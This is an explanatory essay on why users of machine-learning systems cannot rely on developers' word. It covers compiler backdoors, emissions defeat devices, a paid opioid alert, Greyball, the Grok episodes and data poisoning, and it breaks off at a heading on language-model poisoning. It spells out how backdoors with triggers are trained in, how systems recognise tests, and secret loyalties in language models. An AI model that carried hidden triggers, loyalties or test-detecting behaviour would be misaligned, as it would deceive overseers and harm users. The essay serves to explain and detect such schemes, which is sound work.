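# Rigged and tampered machine-learning systems: why the developer's word is not enough

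## What does someone who uses a machine-learning system take on trust?

In machine learning, a developer makes software by collecting past cases instead of writing out rules. A training program then searches for a set of numbers that reproduces the known outcomes of those cases. Lenders use such software to score borrowers, and hospitals use it to read scans. It can give biased or false results because the people who built it meant it to, or because somebody altered its data, numbers or code. Most of the people who depend on the results had no part in building the system and cannot look inside it, so they trust more people and things than they may realise.

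### A bank buys a loan model

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to build software for approving loans. The bank hands over records of 200,000 past loans. Each record holds what the bank knew about the applicant (income, debts, years in the job) and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data.

The contractor turns them into a model, which is a mathematical function. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, write it as y = f_θ(x). Here x is the list of facts about one applicant, y is the answer, and θ is the set of weights, the values that training tunes. A toy model with two weights might compute a score as 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt. Real models chain together many such sums, and with millions of weights, no single weight has a meaning that a loan officer could read from it.

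Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program computes answers for past loans, measures how far they are from what happened (this measure is called the loss function), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. The contractor keeps 40,000 of the records out of this process and tests the finished model on them. A good score on these held-out loans is evidence that the model has learned a pattern and not just memorised its examples. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the held-out loans come from the same files as the rest, so a distortion that runs through all the records will not lower the score.

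The model is then deployed to score new applicants, and its weights stay fixed. The software around it has settings, such as the score above which the bank lends, or what happens when an applicant leaves the income field blank. If someone raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, the bank rejects more applicants even though the weights haven't changed.

Someone is responsible for each of these parts, and the bank can see little of most of them. In this example, the contractor runs the model on rented machines, and the bank sends in applications over the internet.

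| Link | Who controls it | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The bank, for its own records; the contractor, for anything it adds, drops or relabels | Its own records, but not the version that went into training |
| Training code | The contractor | Nothing, unless the contract grants a look at the source |
| Training run | The contractor and the cloud company | A reported test score |
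| Weights | The contractor, and the publisher of any ready-made model it started from | Nothing; a huge file of numbers if the contractor hands the model over |
| Software libraries | Outside programmers, often strangers to the contractor too | Names and version numbers, if the contractor lists them |
| Hardware | Chip makers and the cloud company | Next to nothing |
| Settings | Staff at the bank and at the contractor | The ones its own staff choose |

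The bank in this arrangement has black-box access, which means it can only send inputs and see outputs. If the contractor handed over the model itself, the bank would have white-box access and could also read the model's weights and structure.

The contractor doesn't have a complete view of the system either. Developers save time by using shared tools, pre-trained models and datasets, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a security weakness. The tools contain millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors. A compromised pre-trained model may compromise every system built on it, and an attacker can undermine a dataset by changing a small part of it. Corrupting a model through its training examples is called data poisoning.

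The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists what an attacker might control while a model is being trained: some of the data, their labels, the weights, or the code, including the random number generator. It singles out outsourced training, which is what the bank has bought, as a setting where control of the code is enough to plant hidden behaviour.

### Two meanings of "chain of trust"

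Toreini and colleagues use the phrase "chain of trust" to describe how trust passes, or fails to pass, between the stages of a machine-learning project, from collecting data through training and testing to daily use. Work at one stage may affect trust only much later. For instance, cleaning the data better can remove a bias, but customers gain confidence only when they notice fairer decisions or read about them. The stages also repeat, since developers retrain their models on new data. A scandal at any stage can damage trust in the whole service.

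This is a chain of human attitudes. Toreini and colleagues acknowledge that people can often assess a model only by its outcomes, so they judge whether it is offered in good faith by judging the organisation that built or runs it. The bank is therefore still relying on the contractor's word.

Security engineers mean something more mechanical and build it from two tools. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file; any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

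In NIST's glossary entry *chain of trust*, each piece of software that runs as a computer starts up must measure the next one, usually by taking its hash, before handing over control. The chain has to begin somewhere, and NIST's *roots of trust* defines that beginning as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In the Aerospace Corporation's spacecraft requirements, for example, the chain starts from trusted hardware. The craft's built-in start-up software must then check the boot loader, the configuration file and the operating system, in that order, each against its signature.

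A chain like this catches a file that someone swapped after the signing, but if the contractor who holds the key rigs the loan model before signing it, every check still passes. So the engineers' chain is only part of what the bank needs. The whole chain of trust is the sequence of people, data, software and hardware that must each be sound for a system's result to be trustworthy.

### Intent, tampering and honest error

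Some years after the bank bought the model, an employee notices that it refuses far more applicants from one district than their repayment record would justify. The contractor may have built it that way to favour another client who lends there. That would make the contractor a malicious designer, meaning someone with authority over a system's construction who makes it serve an undisclosed purpose. Volkswagen's engineers did this when they wrote engine software that recognised emissions tests. Or the contractor may have been honest, and an employee with a grudge or an intruder may have tampered with the model, meaning they changed it without authorisation. It may also have been an oversight, if the bank had closed its branch in the district years ago and nobody considered that its records from there were few and odd.

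*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides such cases into intentional failures, which involve an adversary, and unintentional ones, such as testing a system under unrealistic conditions. A provider rigging a model and an outsider corrupting it during download both count as intentional, but they are very different problems for the bank. If an outsider corrupted the file, the contractor can help the bank and has a clean original to compare it with. If the contractor rigged the model, the original is rigged too, and the bank's copy will match it exactly.

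Suppose one contractor training a loan-approval model deliberately drops a district's good borrowers from the training data, and another loses the same records through a clumsy file conversion. If everything else is equal, their models will have identical weights and refuse the same applicants, so examining the model can't show whether the records were left out on purpose. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as emails, logs, or the data's provenance, which is a record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it.

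The employee at least had a pattern to notice, but a backdoor is harder to detect. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger, and the system behaves normally otherwise. In the loan model, the trigger might be a request for exactly €19,317, which the model always approves. Probably none of the 40,000 held-out loans was for that sum, so the backdoor would not change the test score.

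### Thompson's compiler

Users can ask for white-box access, or at least for the source code, and have an expert read it, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a prize lecture why reading might not be enough. Programmers write source code, which people can follow. A compiler, itself a program, translates it into an executable, the long string of machine instructions that the computer runs and that hardly anyone can read. An expert who inspects the source code is therefore trusting the compiler to have translated it faithfully.

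*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that added an extra password, known to Thompson, when it translated the Unix login program. On its own, this change would have been easy to find in the compiler's source. But compilers are usually written in their own language, and an older copy translates the source of the new one. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. After one round, the source could be restored to its original form. Every compiler built from that clean source still inherited both changes and added the password to the login program.

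A program can contain something that its source code does not. Thompson's harmless example was the code number for a special character, the vertical tab. Someone types the number 11 into the compiler's source once and builds the compiler. Afterwards they can replace the number in the source with the symbol for a vertical tab, because the existing executable already contains the number. The backdoor persists in the same way. Thompson also remarked that the same fault would be called a bug if it were unintentional.

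Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had built the attack he described. Russ Cox obtained the original code and ran it for *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and was finished by June 1975. Thompson had let another Unix group take a copy of the altered compiler. Because of a mistake in the attack, the compiler grew slightly every time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the self-copying, but by Thompson's account they never worked out what it was.

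### The reply: compile it twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test for this problem, developed from a few sentences by the programmer Henry Spencer. For two decades, the standard view had been that nothing practical could be done. Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source s. The suspect compiler is A and its published source is s. In the simplest case A compiled itself, so A = c(s, A). The test uses an unrelated compiler, T, as follows.

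1. Use T to build B = c(s, T). B will not match A byte for byte, because T generates different machine code. But if A is honest, both carry out the same source, so they must translate any program in the same way.
2. Use B to build C = c(s, B). If A is honest, C must equal A down to the last bit.

If the suspect compiler A carries a self-copying change that is missing from its source, a second compiler T should not add that change when it compiles the source to produce B. C, which B produces from the same source, is then clean and doesn't match A. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a T that doesn't contain the same trick. T may be slow, or even malicious in other ways. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to match, but the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler proved the result formally and demonstrated it on four compilers,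 including GCC, which is very widely used in industry, and a small one corrupted on purpose.

Wheeler points out in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that passing this test only entitles a reviewer to read the source in place of the executable. Someone still has to read the source, which may contain unpleasant surprises.

Programmers have since extended the idea from compilers to software in general. *Lila* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if the same source in the same software environment always gives a bit-for-bit identical program. Third parties can then check a published program against its source. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), the makers of the Bitcoin software adopted the practice in 2011 to guard against a doctored version that would steal people's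 coins.

However, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a gap in these defences. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, they reproduced Thompson's attack without tampering with a compiler. Instead, they altered one copy of a tool that trims finished programs and placed it among the ready-made files used to build a version of Linux. The implant reached 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that they could start from a command line, and no functional test failed. Wheeler's comparison misses the implant because the same trimming tool runs on both sides, and a reproducible build that starts from the same files reproduces it.

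The remedy is to shrink the set of ready-made files that users must trust. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), the developers of Guix, a Linux system, reported that they could build more than 22,000 software packages from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand. However, a 25-megabyte program still controlled the process. All of this software also runs on hardware, and Wheeler concedes that testing two things for equality is fundamentally harder with hardware than with software.

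So Thompson's moral was too strong for ordinary software. An outsider with enough patience can now check that a program matches its source code without taking the maker's word for it, and the bank could in principle demand this check for the libraries and tools that its contractor used. Wheeler's test is useful because people can read the source code it checks a program against, but no such text exists for a trained model's weights. The nearest equivalent is the training data together with the training code, and developers cannot normally rerun the training and get exactly the same weights. Even if they could, the bank's expert would still have 160,000 loan records to read, none of which states the rule the model follows.

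## How have designers built systems to favour an outcome, and how were they caught?

Nearly all the proven cases of rigging come from conventional software. In those systems a programmer wrote the rule into the code, so an investigator with the right file could read it, which an expert cannot do with a trained model. These cases are still useful because guilty pleas and company emails have established what the designers intended. The Volkswagen case is the best documented.

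### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which researchers have linked to respiratory illness. The US tightened its limits on these gases in stages, and carmakers had to comply fully from model year 2007. When Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, it admitted to the US Department of Justice that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new limits and attracted enough American buyers.

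Regulators tested each car model on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. They published the exact speeds the test driver had to follow. This made the test fair and repeatable, but it also gave Volkswagen's engineers a pattern to look for.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the rule from the engine computer's code. The computer measured the time t since the car first passed a set speed, and the distance d it had covered. For each official test i, the software held two curves, L_i and U_i, giving the smallest and largest distance that a car on that test could have covered at each moment. The car stayed in test mode as long as at least one test satisfied

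L_i(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ U_i(s) for every moment s up to t.

When the car went outside a test's pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode. The main US test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km, so a commuter who drives 30 km in that time goes outside its curves well before the end. Bosch's manuals for the engine computer show five pairs of curves in 2007 and seven by 2009, and later versions of the software had ten.

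The rule had to avoid missing a test, because a car that ran dirty on the dynamometer would have exposed the scheme. Running clean on the road by mistake mattered little to Volkswagen until 2012, when hardware began to fail in customers' cars. Its engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out the loosest test profiles. Volkswagen sent the new check to cars already on the road as a software update, and its employees told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

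In test mode, the software altered the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating exhaust lowers nitrogen oxides but makes more soot, which clogs a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen's larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution instead, and the software injected less of it on the road so that the cars could have a smaller urea tank and more luggage space.

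The engineers knew that the function, borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, existed only to beat the test. In May 2006 one of them said so in an email to colleagues and warned that they could not use it like this in the American cars. That autumn, lower-ranking engineers took their objections to a head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told the people at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

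### The road tests

The outsiders who exposed the scheme had no access to the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two worst cars were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, where they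 emitted about half and just over a third of the limit.

The engineers had scanned all three cars for fault codes beforehand and found none, which made a broken part an unlikely cause of high readings on the road. A broken part would also have raised the laboratory readings, so the informative result was the gap between the same car's road and laboratory readings. The engineers accused nobody, named no manufacturer in their summary and confined their conclusions to the three cars. The university's news service, WVU Today, confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two worst were Volkswagens.

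The regulators needed about 18 months to get an explanation for the gap. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to handle the regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate, and offered a series of technical fixes and false explanations. The regulators ran more tests and asked more specific questions. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators had demanded an explanation. By then the regulators had put the emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

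Volkswagen sold cars with the software for over six years, and every model passed the regulators' own test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a further $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

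### Reading the firmware

Contag and colleagues did their work after the confession, without Bosch's source code or Volkswagen's help. They used Bosch manuals traded online by hobbyists who tune car engines. They took the firmware, the program stored in the engine computer, from the same hobbyists and from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They could not be certain that the manuals were genuine, but they checked that the key parts matched the code.

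They then wrote a program called CurveDiff to search firmware for this trick. It looks for two curve look-ups that use the same time value as input but different curves, followed by a check that the distance driven lies between the two results. It then compares the curves with the published test cycles. A match is hard to explain away, because ordinary engine control doesn't depend on the shape of an official test.

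The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, and it finished analysing 924 of them, typically in under two minutes each. It flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 (44%). "Defeat device" is the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the flagged images. In the other 73, the manufacturer had switched the check off by entering values that no drive could satisfy. For 247 images, the researchers also confirmed that the check's outcome changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. Each image is a software version that may run in many thousands of cars.

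CurveDiff finds only the kind of defeat device that its makers already understood. It would have missed the one they found by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose firmware contained no test curves. Fiat's software had two schedules for cleaning the trap that captures nitrogen oxides, one labelled for official approval tests and one for real driving. The test schedule could start a cleaning only within 1,600 seconds of the engine starting (just under 27 minutes), which is about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared.

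The study also suggests that the carmakers were not the only designers. Bosch built the engine computer and wrote its software. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers write any of the code, though carmakers adjust it by setting constants, such as the points on the curves. The researchers saw strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had enabled them. Bosch's manual gave Volkswagen's version an innocuous name, "customer-specific acoustic condition". A third firm, the engineering company IAV, agreed to plead guilty to helping design and test the cheating software and to pay $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. A buyer who asks only the company that sells the product may therefore be asking just one of several designers.

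Cases are much harder to prove when the manufacturer does not confess. In July 2026 five carmakers (Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan) largely won the first stage of a London case over alleged defeat devices, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The trial examined 20 sample cars to represent those of a much larger group of owners. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the judge rejected most of the main accusations but found some grounds for criticism. Compensation was still undecided in November, when Mercedes argued that its customers had lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

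### The alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors' offices free software for keeping patient records. It made money partly from drug companies that paid for alerts to appear on the doctors' screens. Unlike Volkswagen, it let users see exactly what its software did, but it hid the reason.

In 2020 Practice Fusion accepted as true the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes how the company courted an opioid maker that was worried about doctors prescribing lower doses. The department's later press release, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*, names the drug maker as Purdue Pharma, the seller of OxyContin. Purdue agreed to pay $144,600 for an analysis of past records and $815,100 for work on the alert. Practice Fusion's staff had estimated that the alert would bring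 in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue.

The software prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan when a patient had reported pain of at least four out of ten twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed a pain questionnaire. It offered a menu of nine options, which presented opioids, including the extended-release kind that Purdue sold, as equal to physical therapy and paracetamol. Purdue's marketing staff had asked for extended-release opioids to appear. US guidelines issued four months before the launch preferred non-opioid treatment for chronic pain, and recommended that doctors who did start a patient on opioids begin with the immediate-release kind. People designing the alert had read those guidelines and left them out of the alert.

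The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. That comparison can't show how much the alert changed prescribing, since a doctor with more pain patients would trigger more alerts and prescribe more painkillers. Practice Fusion's own analysis, presented to Purdue in December 2016, found that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain afterwards.

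Tens of thousands of practices used the software, and their doctors could read every word of the alert. A doctor who compared the menu with the guidelines could have seen that the advice was poor, but poor advice is common, so this wouldn't have shown that anyone had paid for it. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines, so reading it wouldn't have helped much either. Federal investigators built the case from internal emails. In one, a manager told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal", meaning Purdue's expected return on investment; they would explain it in person. A sales executive later admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his laptop to obstruct the investigation. The public learned of the scheme only when the settlement was announced in January 2020, as the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed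 opioids to doctors* (2020) reported.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that about $118.6 million of this settled civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts, which remain allegations. The company also had to have an independent body approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

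In March 2018, while the alert was still running, the medical researchers Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) warned of almost exactly this in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*. They wrote that designers could, without users knowing, program clinical software to raise their own profits, for instance by recommending drugs in which they had a stake. They also expected that people would be tempted to build systems that steer doctors towards actions that improve a hospital's quality scores without improving care, or that recognise when a regulator is reviewing them. They wrote that designers need to reckon with the existing tension in American health care between improving health and making a profit, because the people who build and buy these systems are unlikely to be the ones who treat patients. Their examples of misconduct came from Uber and Volkswagen, because nobody had yet exposed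 a case in medicine.

Nichols (2019), in *Bribing the Machine*, argued that outside parties would try to corrupt algorithms for their own benefit, and called for openness about both an algorithm's content and its development. The Practice Fusion case suggests that openness about development matters more. Every user could already see the alert's content, but showing it 230 million times did not expose the scheme.

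### Sabre and Greyball

American Airlines had favoured itself through software decades earlier. Its Sabre reservation system showed travel agents flights from American and other airlines. Agents tended to book from the top of the first screen, and in the early 1980s American's ranking rules placed its own flights above rival flights that often suited the traveller better. The rivals complained, and they didn't need access to the code to do so, because anyone with a terminal could see the order of the flights. Robert Crandall, American's president, defended the practice to Congress as the commercial reason for building such a system. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned this kind of bias in 1984.

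Uber's Greyball worked more like Volkswagen's software, but it tried to identify inspectors rather than detect a test. Char and colleagues describe it as a tool for predicting which people hailing a ride might be undercover officers. The reporter Mike Isaac revealed it in the *New York Times* in March 2017, using documents and interviews with current and former employees. By his account, Uber had used it since 2014 in cities where its service was restricted or banned. Staff looked for clues such as a user who repeatedly opened the app near a government office, or a credit card tied to a police credit union. The app then showed that user fake cars, or none at all. This gave Uber time to operate before officials could gather evidence against it. Uber defended the program as protection against people who broke its terms of service, but within days of the report it said it would stop using Greyball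 against regulators.

An official who couldn't get a car couldn't tell whether the drivers were just busy. To spot the pattern, the city would have had to compare the official's screen with an ordinary customer's on the same street.

### Grok

The 2025 episodes with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, clearly involve a learned model, and the evidence about intent is weaker.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on unrelated subjects. The replies were public on X, and users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions placed before each user's question. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the usual review. If so, this was tampering rather than design. Whoever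 wrote the instruction evidently meant it to affect the replies, but xAI named neither the person nor a motive, and nobody outside the company could check its account. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

The July episode was weaker evidence of rigging, though it looked worse at first. Users who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion on contested subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, saw in its displayed reasoning that it was searching for Musk's posts. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. He guessed that the model had connected two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and changed the prompt.

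That explanation is plausible, but a company that had deliberately trained the habit into the model could have given the same one, and users would have seen the same searches. Investigators of Volkswagen could point to the curves and then to the email about them, whereas the cause of Grok 4's habit lay somewhere in its weights. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model with this habit to argue for studying secret loyalties, which are trained dispositions to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing it. No public evidence shows that anyone intended Grok 4 to have a secret loyalty.

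### What carries over to learned models

Volkswagen's trick carries over easily to machine learning. Its engineers needed an emissions test with recognisable features and a reason to make the cars behave differently when those features were absent. People who evaluate learned models also reuse standard questions and published datasets, and a model can learn to distinguish these from ordinary use without anyone programming it to do so.

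The bank from the earlier example could run a version of the road test by comparing the model's decisions on its test file with its decisions on real applicants. But the West Virginia engineers could measure nitrogen oxides without relying on Volkswagen's word, and the bank has no equivalent instrument for checking whether a decision was correct. It learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

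CurveDiff is the method least suited to learned models, because it depends on the rule being a recognisable piece of code in the firmware. A learned model could apply the same rule through thousands of weights that it also uses for legitimate tasks. Emails, contracts and payments are still just as useful as evidence, since somebody has to decide what a model should favour and arrange its training. An outsider usually sees them only after a leak or when an authority can compel the company to hand them over.

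| Case | How long it ran | Who detected it | What they had access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | US cars of model years 2009–2016 | University engineers, then regulators | The cars and their exhaust |
| Fiat 500X (not admitted when reported) | Not established | A German environmental group, then Contag and colleagues | Exhaust measurements, then firmware and manuals |
| Practice Fusion | July 2016 to spring 2019 | Federal investigators | Internal emails and contracts |
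| Sabre | Early 1980s to 1984 | Rival airlines, then regulators | The screens that travel agents used |
| Greyball | 2014 to 2017 | Employees, through a reporter | Internal documents and first-hand knowledge |
| Grok's altered prompt | Hours in May 2025 | Users of X | Public replies |
| Grok's searches for Musk's views (intent unproven) | Days in July 2025 | Users | The model's displayed working |

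The table includes only detected cases, so it can't show how common rigging is or what share of it is detected. It probably also makes detection look easier than it is. Most of these schemes left a trace that people could see or measure, or involved enough employees that one of them talked, and a scheme with neither weakness would be missing from the table.

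## How can a hidden behaviour be trained into a model?

An expert who read the contractor's training program line by line would learn almost nothing about which loans the finished model approves. Much the same program could train a model to read X-rays. In the notation of the loan model, the task that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out for such a program is to find the weights θ that minimise

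Σ L(f_θ(x_i), z_i).

Here x_i holds the facts of past case i, z_i is its recorded outcome (the label), and L is the loss function. The model's behaviour therefore follows from the cases, the labels and the loss. Someone who wants a particular result can change any of these without changing the program.

### Choices in plain view

Some of these choices favour somebody without being hidden. The contractor has to decide, for example, which past loans to label as bad, and could defend either a broad or a narrow definition. If a loan counts as bad whenever the borrower was once a month late, the model will learn to refuse people with irregular wages, many of whom pay late but repay in full. If only loans that the bank wrote off count as bad, the same people will look safe.

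The relative cost of different errors is another such choice, and here the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the bank also buys a model that estimates the probability p that a card payment is fraudulent, and freezes the card when p is high enough. Freezing an honest customer's card is a false alert, with cost c_FP (for "false positive"). Letting a fraud through is a missed case, with cost c_FN ("false negative"). For a payment with probability p of fraud:

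- freezing the card costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, since the customer is honest with probability 1 − p;
- doing nothing costs p × c_FN on average.

Freezing is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the software should raise an alert when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

For small payments, the bank reckons that embarrassing an honest customer at the till costs it four times as much as missing a fraud. With c_FP = 4 and c_FN = 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. But the contractor also charges for each alert it investigates. It sets c_FP to 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. The software now also flags every payment with a probability of fraud above 0.5 and up to 0.8. If the probabilities are accurate, between 20% and 50% of those customers are honest. For 1,000 payments with p = 0.6, the sums are as follows.

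| | At the bank's costs (4 and 1) | At the contractor's costs (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all 1,000 cards | 400 × 4 = 1,600 | 400 × 1 = 400 |
| Freeze none | 600 × 1 = 600 | 600 × 1 = 600 |
| Cheaper choice | Freeze none | Freeze all |

The bank ends up 1,000 units worse off, 400 honest customers have frozen cards, and the contractor has 1,000 more investigations to bill for. The model's estimates of fraud are as good as before. If someone at the bank finds the number and objects to it, the contractor can reply that it takes fraud seriously.

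The number need not even appear among the settings. The training program can multiply the loss on each kind of error by its cost. With the usual loss function for probabilities, the model then learns to output the score

s = c_FN × p / (c_FN × p + c_FP × (1 − p)),

which passes 0.5 exactly when p passes the threshold above. The software can show an unremarkable cut-off of 0.5 whichever costs the designer chose. To recover them, an outsider would have to compare many scores with how often the payments really turned out to be fraudulent.

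Schneier (2022), in *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, quotes researchers who found that someone who controls only the order of the training data can poison a model, even if the data itself has not been tampered with. They imagined a credit-scoring system made sexist by training it first on ten rich men and ten poor women.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

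Data poisoning can serve two aims, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call model sabotage and model subversion. In sabotage, the attacker wants the model to perform worse, while in subversion it should work well but also serve the attacker, whether through a constant political slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about the slant, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politics.

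The difference shows up in the arithmetic of training. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, the program minimises

(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on poisoned examples).

When poisoned examples contradict clean ones, no set of weights can fit both, and the model gets worse at its job. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved that under fairly smooth conditions this damage grows with the square of the poisoned share of the data, so halving that share cuts the damage to a quarter. Their experiments with language models did not fit this rule. The damage still followed a power of the poisoned share, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and length of training. They studied general decline in performance, at higher shares of poison than an attacker planting a backdoor would use.

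A backdoor avoids the contradiction. Suppose the contractor adds 200 invented loans to the 160,000 real ones in the training file. Each invented loan is for exactly €19,317 and is marked as repaid, however poor the applicant. The model can reduce its loss on both the real and the invented loans by learning the ordinary pattern for other sums and "approve" for this one. The invented loans make up only 0.12% of the file, but that is enough because hardly any real borrower asks for €19,317, so the real loans do little to counteract them.

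If the backdoor changes the model's output only on loans that contain the trigger, accuracy on the bank's test loans can fall by at most the share with the trigger. Even if two of the 40,000 held-out loans were for €19,317, and the model got both wrong, the score would drop by 0.005 percentage points. Training a model without a backdoor twice, from different starting weights, would usually change the score by more than that. The bank could find 200 loans it never made by comparing the training file with its records, but only if the contractor handed over the file it really used.

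### BadNets

In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced this attack on neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple sums. In their scenario, a buyer in much the same position as the bank specifies the network's structure, pays an outsider to train it, and accepts the weights only if the model reaches a target accuracy on examples the buyer held back. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can make the ordinary network's weights both perform the buyer's task and detect the trigger. The trainer therefore doesn't have to add a separate detector, as Volkswagen's engineers did, which the buyer would notice.

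BadNets started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. It then trained 90 models, one for each way of misreading one digit as another when a single pixel in a normally dark corner was bright. On clean images, each model's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the original network's. On images with the bright pixel, the attack failed at most 0.09% of the time.

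The researchers then turned to American traffic signs. A sticker about the size of a Post-it note made the rigged detectors misclassify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three rigged models, and 90.0% for the untampered one. But in the model whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer could have spotted this drop by checking each type of sign separately.

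Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues took a rigged model for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading a ready-made model. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on Swedish signs without the sticker and 61.6% accurate with it. In a Swedish model made from an untampered American one, the sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

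The attacker in these experiments had full control of the training. Gu and colleagues reported that the digit attack worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the data. A contractor could easily add that many, but nobody outside a company could realistically supply a tenth of its model's training data.

### How much poison a language model needs

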